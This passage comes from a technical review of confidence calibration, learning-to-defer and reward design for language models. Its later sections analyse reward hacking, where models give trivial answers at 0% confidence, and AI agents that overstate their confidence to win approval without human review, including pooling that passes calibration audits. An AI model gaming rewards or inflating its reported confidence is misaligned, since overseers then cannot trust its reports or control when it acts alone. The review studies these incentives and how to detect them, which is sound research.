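A likely reason the one-vs-all loss did worst is that each new expert adds another prediction for the same network to learn, so the experts may take up a growing share of its training. The shrinking gap does not explain the result, because at the loss's minimum each label's output equals that label's probability, however many experts there are.

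Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues criticize all these losses, including PiCCE, in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026). When several experts are right, PiCCE rewards the one with the highest score and lowers the scores of the others. An expert who starts slightly ahead can therefore stay ahead. In a simulation with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that more than one expert got right.

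Their own loss uses a softmax for the labels and a separate logistic function for each expert, and it averages the experts' penalties instead of summing them. Label probabilities therefore sum to one, no expert's estimate can exceed 100%, and adding experts does not change their total weight. On CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, this system was 91.8% accurate with 8 experts and 91.9% with 32. The asymmetric softmax fell from 86.0% to 78.3%, and PiCCE stayed at about 86%. The classifier alone reached about 91%, so the other two systems would have been more accurate without any experts.

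This loss comes close to the separate training that Mozannar and Sontag argued against, because the expert's answers have no effect on the penalty for the classifier's labels. It does not train a small classifier to specialize in cases that the experts find hard. The main comparisons measure accuracy rather than the calibration of the experts' estimates. Several losses now give both the right decision and the right probabilities at their minimum, but researchers have not settled which one does so best in a trained network.

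### Experts who change

An expert's accuracy can change during a workday. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. They correctly recognized 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

An estimate of an expert's accuracy that ignores the time of day can be calibrated on average but wrong at any given hour. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time in the morning and 70% in the afternoon, a classifier is right 85% of the time in both, and the two halves of the day have equally many cases. A system that uses only the expert's average accuracy of 80% never defers, and its accuracy is 85%. A system that defers only in the morning reaches 87.5%.

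Mou and colleagues let the deferral score depend on the expert's recent record by using a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. In simulations with photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, this system was more accurate than one that ignored time. It gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it defers, so it is missing labels in the same way a lender is. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it gets no evidence that the expert has recovered. It still uses the original softmax loss, so its estimates can exceed 100%.

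Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, address the missing evidence by sometimes choosing at random among the labels and the available experts. In the basic version of their method, the probability of a random choice falls to 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth. Under assumptions that include scores being linear in the inputs, they prove an upper limit on how much the system's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed deferral rule. The limit falls to a tenth when the number of cases grows a thousandfold. The limit applies to the decisions and does not guarantee that the system's estimates of the experts' accuracy are calibrated.

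## Language models rewarded for answering or abstaining

Reinforcement learning can teach language models when to abstain. The model writes several responses to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the score depends on both the answer and its stated confidence, training can make the confidence more accurate. But the score also influences which answers the model gives, so a badly chosen score can train it to give answers that are certain to be wrong.

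### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring is one reason models keep stating falsehoods confidently. A guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

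This grading also affects which systems developers choose. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers tested a simple precaution on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the precaution. But wrong answers also fell, from about 28% of questions to 9%, and the score with one point deducted per error rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

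Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold t and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Abstaining still earns nothing. If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with 1 − t as the cost of abstaining. The researchers want benchmarks to state the penalty in each question, although all four leading models they tested scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9.

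### What a single threshold leaves open

Like a count of misclassifications, this penalty depends only on whether the stated confidence reaches a threshold, so it does not reward accurate probabilities. Suppose a system answers whenever the model states at least 75% confidence, and each correct answer earns 1 point while each error loses 3. On 60 of 100 questions the model's answer has an 80% chance of being right, and on the other 40 it has a 50% chance. If the model states these probabilities, the system answers only the first 60 questions, gets 48 right and 12 wrong, and scores 48 − 36 = 12.

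A second model outputs 99% confidence on the first 60 questions and 1% on the rest. The system answers the same questions and gets the same score, but the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.31 instead of zero.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with a reward of this kind. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0, which puts the threshold at 50%. When they then told the model to answer every question and state its confidence, its ECE was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 of a model trained only to be correct. Learning when to abstain at one threshold had taught the model little about stating probabilities. This is not a pure test of the argument, because training never rewarded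 the stated confidence itself.

### Stating a different threshold each time

Training could instead cover many thresholds by putting a different one in each prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, drawing thresholds at random between 0 and 100%. The model's abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold, and the model abstained too often even at 0%, where it should always have answered. They concluded that random thresholds make the training signal too noisy.

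*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific cause in GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO generates a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses abstain and the other four are wrong. Abstentions get a reward of 0, and wrong answers get −1 at a threshold of 50% or −9 at 90%. After GRPO's adjustment, the rewards are +1 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers at both thresholds, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It can affect training only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on.

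The researchers therefore removed the division by the standard deviation. Without it, a few prompts with high thresholds could dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%. To limit their influence, the researchers multiplied all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)^b and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. This does not change when answering is worthwhile, because every reward at a given threshold is multiplied by the same positive number.

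When the stated threshold increased from 10% to 90%, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but at the 90% threshold it still fell about 9 points short of the requested accuracy.

### Averaging over thresholds

Wu, Liu and colleagues had more success with another method, in which the model states a confidence r and the reward averages the results of using r at every threshold. The derivation is simplest if a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one costs t and abstaining earns nothing. These are Kalai and colleagues' payoffs multiplied by 1 − t, so the best decision is the same. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns

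p × (1 − t) − (1 − p) × t = p − t

on average. The system answers at every threshold up to r and abstains above it. With all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally likely, the expected reward is

∫ (p − t) dt from 0 to r = p × r − r²/2.

The expected payoff is highest when the stated confidence, r, equals the probability that the answer is correct, p. If p is 70%, for example, raising the stated confidence from 80% to 81% makes the system answer at thresholds where it loses about 0.1 on average. Lowering it from 60% to 59% makes the system abstain where it would have gained about 0.1. The argument applies to a model that gains nothing from answering beyond these payoffs, not to an agent with its own stake in acting.

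The result is closely related to the Brier score, whose expected penalty is p − 2pr + r². Halving this and subtracting it from p/2 gives the formula above:

p × r − r²/2 = p/2 − (expected Brier penalty) / 2.

The term p/2 does not depend on r, so both rewards favour the same stated confidence. But the term does depend on how likely the answer is to be correct, which matters when the model can choose between answers.

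The thresholds need not count equally, as long as each has some weight. Different weights produce different scoring rules:

| Weight on threshold t | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r − r²/2 | −r²/2 |
| 1 / (1 − t) | r | r + ln(1 − r) |
| 1 / (t(1 − t)), for t from ε to 1 − ε | ln(r/ε) | ln((1 − r)/(1 − ε)) |

The first row is half the Brier-based reward. The third is the logarithmic score with a bonus for correct answers. In it, ε is a small number, such as 0.01, that keeps the confidence away from 0 and 100%. Wu, Liu and colleagues used versions of both.

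The weights on the thresholds also determine which errors in confidence are penalized most. If an answer has probability p of being correct, overstating confidence makes the system answer at some thresholds above p, while understating it makes the system abstain at some thresholds below p. Extra weight on high thresholds therefore penalizes overconfidence more than equally large underconfidence.

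### The Behavioral Alignment Score

The second row of the table is the Behavioral Alignment Score, which Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) introduced in *BAS* to evaluate finished models. The score averages Kalai and colleagues' original payoffs, 1 and −t / (1 − t), equally over all thresholds. This gives high thresholds more weight than the payoffs in the derivation above do.

A model that always states 0% confidence scores zero, and the highest possible score is 1. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence scores −1.40, and one stated with 99% scores −3.62. If an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, stating 90% lowers the expected score by 0.039, while stating 70% lowers it by 0.019. With equal weights, as in the first row, either misstatement would lower the expected score by 0.005.

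The researchers tested twelve models. All twelve scored below zero on SimpleQA, so a system that relied on their confidence at all thresholds would have done worse than one that never answered. Their ECE ranged from 49% to 84%. On AIME, a set of difficult competition math problems, GPT-4o got 11.7% of answers right and scored −5.06. A model with that accuracy would get about the same score by stating 99.9% confidence every time. One of Mistral's smaller models was less accurate than GPT-4o but scored much better because it was less overconfident.

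Since the score has no lower limit, a few errors can dominate it. One wrong answer at 99.99% confidence cancels the gain from about eight correct answers stated with near certainty. This is appropriate if users would rely on such an answer even when an error would be extremely harmful. In other applications, a weighting that matches the likely thresholds would be more informative, and Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues allow this in a general version of their score.

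### When a calibration reward changes the answer

So far the answer has been fixed and only the stated confidence has varied. During training, the model can also change its answer, which makes some proper scoring rules harmful.

If a model is rewarded on the Brier score alone and its best available answer has a 50% chance of being correct, giving that answer with 50% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.25. The model can avoid any penalty by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Nonsense scores better than even an answer with a 99% chance of being correct, because any remaining uncertainty adds to the expected penalty.

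Damani and colleagues took a model with 63% accuracy on HotpotQA and continued training it with only the Brier score. Its accuracy and ECE both fell to zero because it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

They solved the problem by adding one point for a correct answer, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If the model states the true probability p, its expected reward is

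p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct now earns 0.25 on average, while nonsense still earns nothing. This reward is exactly twice the average over equally weighted thresholds. The p/2 in that average was half of the point for correctness.

Damani and colleagues also proved that the same repair does not work for the logarithmic score. With a point for correctness, a truthful report then earns

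p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At 50% this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so nonsense with 0% confidence is still better. The expected rewards for truthful reports under the three schemes are:

| Chance that the answer is correct | 0% | 25% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 1 |
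| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1 |

A proper scoring rule avoids this problem exactly when a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence. The logarithmic scheme breaks this condition at low confidence. At a stated confidence of 1%, a correct answer earns 1 + ln 0.01 = −3.61, while a wrong one earns ln 0.99 = −0.01.

A larger reward for correctness cannot fix this completely, because the logarithmic penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. It can work if the confidence has a minimum. If that minimum is 1%, a reward of ln 99, or about 4.6 points, is enough. The third row of the earlier table includes a bonus of this size when ε is 0.01.

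Averages over thresholds satisfy the condition because at each threshold a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved the converse in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Every smooth reward that favours neither false confidence nor worse answers is a weighted average over thresholds, apart from fixed amounts added for correct and wrong answers. Rewarding good decisions across thresholds is therefore almost the same as rewarding truthful confidence without making the answers worse.

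### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary training for correctness, both starting from Qwen2.5-7B and using HotpotQA questions. They also trained a separate classifier to predict when the correctness-trained model was right. The last three columns give averages over six other sets of questions:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
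|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training for correctness alone, the model stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost every answer, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR greatly improved both calibration and this separation. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.9 points lower, which could be due to chance in a test of at most 1,000 questions.

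When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, accuracy was again nearly equal, at 72.7% for RLCR and 72.9% for correctness alone. RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier reached the same ECE but ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. It would therefore have been better for deciding when to abstain on these problems, but it requires training and running a second model.

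RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The analysis improved calibration, but the reward mattered more. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Adding an analysis to the correctness-trained model reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Another way to protect the answers is to apply the calibration reward only to the text that follows them. Damani and colleagues tried this on a model already trained for correctness. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. Like Model A's, the confidence was about right on average but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the first round of training may have left the model at a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers each improve the other.

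When several answers to one question were combined, weighting votes by RLCR's confidence gave higher accuracy than an ordinary vote or picking the most confident answer. But the confidences were not fully consistent. If only one answer can be correct, the confidences in different answers should add up to at most 100%. The totals came close to meeting this limit on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other datasets, so the model could be very confident in two contradictory answers.

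### Do models find the loophole?

Even when a flawed reward favors giving up, training does not always produce that behavior. Damani and colleagues first tested the logarithmic scheme on a toy task, where the model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one. The model soon gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was zero. With the Brier-based reward, accuracy was 34.4% and ECE was 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic scheme did not collapse in this way. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its ECE was 0.07, both slightly worse than with RLCR.

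Tan and colleagues found the problem on ordinary datasets too. They trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B with many different rewards, including on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some of the passages. Accuracy depended on the reward as follows:

| Reward | Giving up pays below | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
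| Correctness plus Brier score | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Behavioral Alignment Score formula | never | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The second column gives a cutoff. When the best available answer is less likely than this to be correct, a nonsense answer earns a higher reward. Doubling the weight on the Brier score is enough to create such a cutoff. As the theory predicts, the relative loss of accuracy was greatest on hard questions, and accuracy fell more under the reward with the higher cutoff.

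Results on other datasets match the theory less closely. On DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, both flawed rewards reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every level of difficulty, although a model trained for correctness alone got 53% of the easy problems right. This is probably because the model is less accurate early in training, so more problems fall below the cutoff, and once it stops attempting them it gets no practice that could raise its accuracy. On another mathematics dataset, BigMath, doubling the Brier score did almost no harm, even on hard problems that a model trained for correctness got right only 32% of the time. The model would have earned more reward by giving up on many of these problems, but it did not learn to do so.

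A sound reward does not guarantee good training. The Behavioral Alignment Score formula offers no gain from giving up, but it gave 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 51% for correctness plus the Brier score. Its penalties can grow without limit, which may have made training unstable, as very high thresholds did for He and colleagues.

A developer who prefers the logarithmic score can make it safer by reducing its weight. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, which removes the incentive to give up as long as the stated confidence is above about 0.5%. On all four datasets, accuracy was then close to that of training for correctness alone.

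They also designed rewards that shift weight between low and high thresholds. With more weight on high thresholds, the trained models tended to be less overconfident. This held for most models and datasets they tested, but not for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many badly formatted responses counted as wrong and distorted the comparison. A developer can use the weights to make one kind of error less likely, even though in theory the same truthful report scores best under every reward in the series.

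### Confidence on unfamiliar tasks

A model that has learned to state accurate confidence on one kind of question may not do so on another. *Confidence is Not Universal* (2026) divides tasks into two families, those that depend mainly on reasoning and those that depend on finding or copying information. Training a model's confidence on one task helped with other tasks in the same family but worsened both calibration and accuracy on tasks in the other family. The proposed explanation is that a single number has to express two kinds of doubt, about whether the reasoning is sound and about whether the model has found the right evidence. Training the model to express the two separately restored transfer between families.

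Other results are more encouraging. RLCR training on HotpotQA roughly halved the original model's average ECE on six other datasets, including mathematics problems. The training may have carried over because HotpotQA requires both finding the right passages and reasoning about them. Even so, the average ECE on the other datasets was 0.21, seven times that on HotpotQA. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on mathematics and found that its calibration error on SimpleQA was similar to that of much larger models such as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That may be a low standard, since all twelve models in the Behavioral Alignment Score tests were badly overconfident on the same questions.

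Testing on a single new dataset can also mislead. The model that Damani and colleagues trained only for correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, because it happened to get about 90% of them right.

Accuracy on new tasks can fall for reasons that have little to do with confidence. In one variant of RLCR, Damani and colleagues trained a model first on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis and then on mathematics. This model's accuracy on other kinds of questions was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained only for correctness. The RLCR model often found the right answer but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A short instruction not to do this raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

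## Agents that need high confidence to act without approval

The rewards in the last section depend on whether an answer is correct and how accurate the stated confidence is. An AI agent may also gain from the approval that high confidence brings. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to change a program without review if it reports at least 80% confidence. Researchers studied similar problems with human experts well before they arose with AI agents.

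### Forecasts that choose the action

Even an expert who doesn't care which decision follows can have a reason to mislead. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher forecast chance of profit. The current forecasts are 67% for solar and 40% for wind. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 33% chance. The company uses a strictly proper score to pay the expert for improving the forecast of the chosen project. It pays nothing for the other forecast, because it never learns how that project would have turned out.

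If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have not improved the wind forecast. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse project, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can guarantee truthful forecasts when the forecasts fully determine which action is taken and only that action's outcome becomes known. This is because an expert has no reason to forecast accurately for an action that won't be taken.

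Chen and colleagues proved that choosing partly at random solves this problem. The company must give every project some chance of being picked and divide the chosen project's score by that chance. If it picks solar 5% of the time, it multiplies the solar score by 20, so on average the solar forecast counts as much as if the company always tried solar. The honest expert now expects to earn 2/9, and claiming that wind has no chance would cost 0.32. The researchers compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per test. If every question might be graded, and those less likely to be graded count for more, students have no reason to neglect any.

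The drawback is that the company sometimes makes the worse investment on purpose. It can do this as rarely as it likes, but if a project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen, its score must be multiplied by 1,000. For a coding agent, the random trials could do less harm, because a developer can run some of the rejected changes in a test environment.

Rewarding accuracy can also favour actions that are bad but predictable. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) consider an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. Under the Brier score, the expert scores better by recommending a project that is certain to fail than one with a 50% chance of success. The same incentive led Damani and colleagues' model to give trivial answers with 0% confidence.

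Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a payment rule can strictly reward an expert's honesty only about which action to recommend and that action's expected value. Rewarding accuracy about anything else, such as how much the outcome might vary, would sometimes favour a worse recommendation. The rules that work are equivalent to selling the expert shares in the project at a rising price. Experts buy until the next share costs more than they expect it to pay, which reveals how valuable they think the project is.

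If a project can only succeed or fail, its expected value reveals its probability of success, so nothing important is lost. RLCR's reward, which adds a point for correctness to the Brier score, is a rule of this kind. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a stated confidence of r,

y − (r − y)² = 2r × y − r².

Stating a confidence of r is like paying a total of r² for 2r shares, each of which pays 1 if the answer is correct.

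### An expert with an interest in the decision

These rules assume that the expert cares only about the payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who also care about the decision. In one example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in either a park or a banquet hall, depending on the forecast chance of rain, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

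Suppose the mayor pays the forecaster by the Brier score and rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%. Suppose also that the rental is worth 0.05 to the forecaster. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 40% loses 0.01 on average by saying 50%, but gains 0.05 from the rental. The mayor can remove this temptation by deducting 0.05 from the payment whenever she rents the hall. Boutilier proved that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision.

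The forecaster may refuse to take part on these terms, especially if the mayor seems likely to rent the hall anyway, so the mayor may have to pay more. She also has to know how large the benefit is. If she knows only that it lies between 0.04 and 0.05 and deducts 0.04, up to 0.01 of it remains, which is enough to justify exaggerating by up to 10 percentage points, since 0.10² = 0.01. Boutilier derives general limits on such exaggeration. These also limit the harm to the mayor, because a small exaggeration changes her decision only near the threshold, where both venues are almost equally good for her.

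If a developer gives an agent a fixed bonus for each approval, the developer can eliminate the incentive this creates by removing the bonus. The problem is harder when the agent gains from approval because it can then earn a reward for completing the task. Deducting that reward would also remove the incentive to do the task well.

### Exaggerating just enough

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse this incentive for AI agents. An agent knows that its action will succeed with probability p, reports a confidence of r, and gets approval with probability q(r). Its payoff is

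w_C × S(r, p) + w_A × q(r) × R.

Here S is a strictly proper score, R is the reward for the task, and w_C and w_A are the weights on calibration and on acting without human approval. For the Brier score, the part of S that depends on the report is −(r − p)².

If the chance of approval rises smoothly with reported confidence, the best report is approximately

r = p + (w_A × R / 2w_C) × (slope of q at p).

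Suppose the calibration weight is 1 and approval is worth 0.05 (w_A × R = 0.05). The chance of approval rises from zero at 50% confidence to certainty at 100%, a slope of 2. The agent then adds 5 points, reporting 65% when the truth is 60%. The agent always gains from some exaggeration under such a rule because the first point lowers its expected score by only 0.0001. Boutilier suggested that smoothly varying random decisions could restore complete honesty if the score penalized errors strongly enough, but by this formula a heavier Brier penalty only makes the exaggeration smaller.

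This exaggeration is fairly harmless, since it mostly preserves the order of the cases. A supervisor who compares reports with outcomes can find the 5-point shift and subtract it, except for cases above 95%, which all get a report of 100%.

A sharp approval threshold does more damage. If the agent gets approval only when it reports at least m, it exaggerates whenever

w_A × R > w_C × (m − p)².

The left side is the gain from approval and the right side is the extra Brier penalty. With a threshold of 0.8 and the same weights as before, exaggeration pays up to a distance of √0.05, or about 0.22. The agent therefore reports 0.8 for every case with a true probability between about 0.58 and 0.8:

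| True probability | Penalty for reporting 80% | Gain from approval | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 79% | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 90% | none needed | 0.05 | 90% |

Reporting more than 80% would increase the penalty without any further gain. Cases at 60%, 70% and 79% are now all reported as 80%, so recalibration can correct their average but cannot separate them.

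The trilemma in the paper's title is between always choosing the most valuable action, always reporting its true probability of success, and always getting approval. No agent can do all three if the most valuable action sometimes has a probability below the threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 80% and a coding agent's best repair for a bug has a 60% chance of working. The agent can report 60% and wait for a human, falsely claim 80%, or make a smaller repair that is 90% likely to work. This impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions. The formulas are more informative because they show which cases an agent would misreport and by how much.

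### How much harm it does

The effect on calibration can be small even when the effect on decisions is large. Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With the threshold at 80%, an honest agent acts alone on 20% of cases, and the exaggerating agent acts alone on 42%. The exaggerating agent's ECE is still 0.025, slightly lower than the 0.03 that RLCR achieved on HotpotQA, and its average Brier penalty rises by 0.004.

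The additional approvals do less harm than their number suggests, because many of them are close to the threshold. Suppose an error is a loss of 1 and referring a case to a human is a loss of 0.2, which makes 80% the right threshold. Exaggeration then raises the average loss from 0.18 to 0.205.

The same gain from approval does far more harm when an error is much worse than a referral. If a referral has a loss of 0.01 and an error has a loss of 1, the right threshold is 99%. The agent then reports 99% for everything above about 77%, and the average loss rises from 0.010 to 0.035.

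A logarithmic score would help here, because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With the same weight, the agent would claim 99% only when the true probability was at least about 94.5%, and the average loss would be 0.011. But, as the last section explained, a logarithmic penalty can make giving up more rewarding than trying. Lovén and colleagues prefer the Brier score because, under a smooth approval rule, the exaggeration it allows depends on the rule's slope but not directly on the true probability, which makes the exaggeration easier to correct.

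### Allowing for exaggeration

A supervisor who knows what approval is worth to the agent can raise the threshold to compensate. If approval is worth 0.02, the agent exaggerates by up to 14 percentage points. The supervisor can require 94% in order to approve exactly the cases above 80%. The agent then reports 94% for cases between 80% and 94%, and reports honestly below 80%. Every approval decision is correct, although many of the reported probabilities are too high.

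Lovén and colleagues proved that a raised threshold of this kind is the best approval rule when possible, and that no rule in which the chance of approval rises linearly with confidence does as well. A supervisor therefore has good reason to use a sharp threshold, even though it encourages agents to exaggerate their confidence.

In the original example, where approval is worth 0.05, the supervisor would have to require a stated confidence of 102%, which is impossible. Even if the supervisor required 100%, the agent would claim certainty whenever its actual confidence was above about 78%. The method also works only if approval is worth the same for every task. If it is worth 0.01 for some tasks and 0.04 for others, the agent exaggerates by up to 10 points on the first group and 20 on the second, so no single threshold suits both.

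### What an audit can detect

In the evenly spread example, reports of exactly 80% are correct only 69% of the time, so an ordinary calibration audit of those reports would reveal the problem even though the overall ECE is low.

Another kind of pooling passes the audit completely. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half its tasks and 67% on the other half. If it reports 81% for all of them, it is perfectly calibrated and always gets approval, although half its actions have a chance of success well below the 80% standard. For this reason, Lovén and colleagues define calibration as reporting the right probability for each case. An agent scored by the Brier rule would have no reason to pool this way, since it could report the 95% cases honestly and still get approval. A reward based on ECE would not discourage this pooling.

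Detecting exaggeration by comparing reports with outcomes takes many cases. If the average exaggeration among the cases checked is Δ, about 6/Δ² outcomes are enough to keep the chance of either a false alarm or a missed detection at 5% or less. That is 480 outcomes for the 11-point exaggeration in the example, 2,400 for 5 points and 60,000 for 1 point. More efficient tests need fewer outcomes, but halving the exaggeration still roughly quadruples the number. Claims of certainty are easier to check because a single failure disproves them.

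A supervisor can see confidence reports clustering just above the threshold before knowing any outcomes, so the clustering gives an earlier warning. It is not proof, because a model may report round numbers more often for other reasons.

### An experiment with 540 configurations

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen-2.5-7B, using 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming. The model wrote up to 32 answers per task, and a program selected the one with the highest payoff, which combined a Brier penalty with a bonus for confidence above a threshold. The researchers used this selection instead of training the model to seek approval. They tested 540 configurations, varying the number of answers, the bonus, the threshold and the random seed.

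They measured confidence by the average probability that the model assigned to the text of its answer. They had first tried asking the model for its confidence, but 93% of the selected answers came with a stated confidence of 100% and the rest with 95%.

Without a bonus, selecting from 32 answers halved the Brier penalty compared with taking a single answer. With the largest bonus, the penalty was 41% higher than with no bonus. The selected answers also clustered just above the threshold. On tasks where the model's usual accuracy was below a 70% threshold, 66% of the selected answers had confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% without selection.

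These results partly follow from the experiment's design, since a rule that rewards confidence above 70% will tend to select answers with that much confidence. The smallest bonus was 0.25, five times the gain in the worked example, so the experiment provides little evidence about small incentives. The researchers measured exaggeration against the model's usual accuracy on each task. Their program had access to the correct answers, so the selected answers could be more accurate than usual, and some of what looked like exaggeration would then be justified confidence.

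The reported effect sizes run from 1.10 to 5.35 standard deviations. The largest is for the prediction that exaggeration is concentrated on tasks below the threshold. Lovén and colleagues warn that this figure is inflated because they compared individual answers instead of task averages. In their control experiment, selecting answers at random gave an even larger effect, 6.47, which they attribute to the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard tasks. The 5.35 result therefore does not show that the bonus caused the difference. The other effects disappeared under random selection, as the theory predicts.

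The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B. All five predictions held again, although the link between larger bonuses and more exaggeration was weaker. They had changed the statistical tests for two predictions after settling on the original plan, and they disclosed both versions. They leave open whether training would teach a model to exaggerate in the same way.

### When a real agent would exaggerate

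The theory requires that training favour reports that lead to approval, but not that the agent reason about deceiving its supervisor. A model trained only with RLCR gains nothing from passing an approval threshold. It would gain if later training rewarded completed tasks and gave no reward for tasks that the model hands to a human.

Training may not teach a model to exaggerate even when exaggerating would increase its reward. With an 80% threshold, raising a report from 60% to 65% only increases the penalty, so the model has to try reporting 80% in such cases before training can reinforce it. Lovén and colleagues proved that training pushes the average report above the truth under the Brier score when reports vary symmetrically and without limits around their average. They also give examples with other kinds of variation where training leaves honest reports unchanged or pushes them down.

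The agent may also have a better option than overstating its confidence. In the bug example, claiming 80% for the 60% repair gains 0.05 and incurs a penalty of 0.04, a net gain of 0.01. If the smaller repair is worth 0.03, the agent gains more by choosing it and reporting its probability honestly. The supervisor then gets an accurate probability but a less valuable repair.

In the model, the agent's estimate of its chance of success is exact. Language models' estimates are only approximate, so exaggeration would add to their existing errors. An overconfident agent that estimates 60% for an action with a 45% chance of success would also report 80%.

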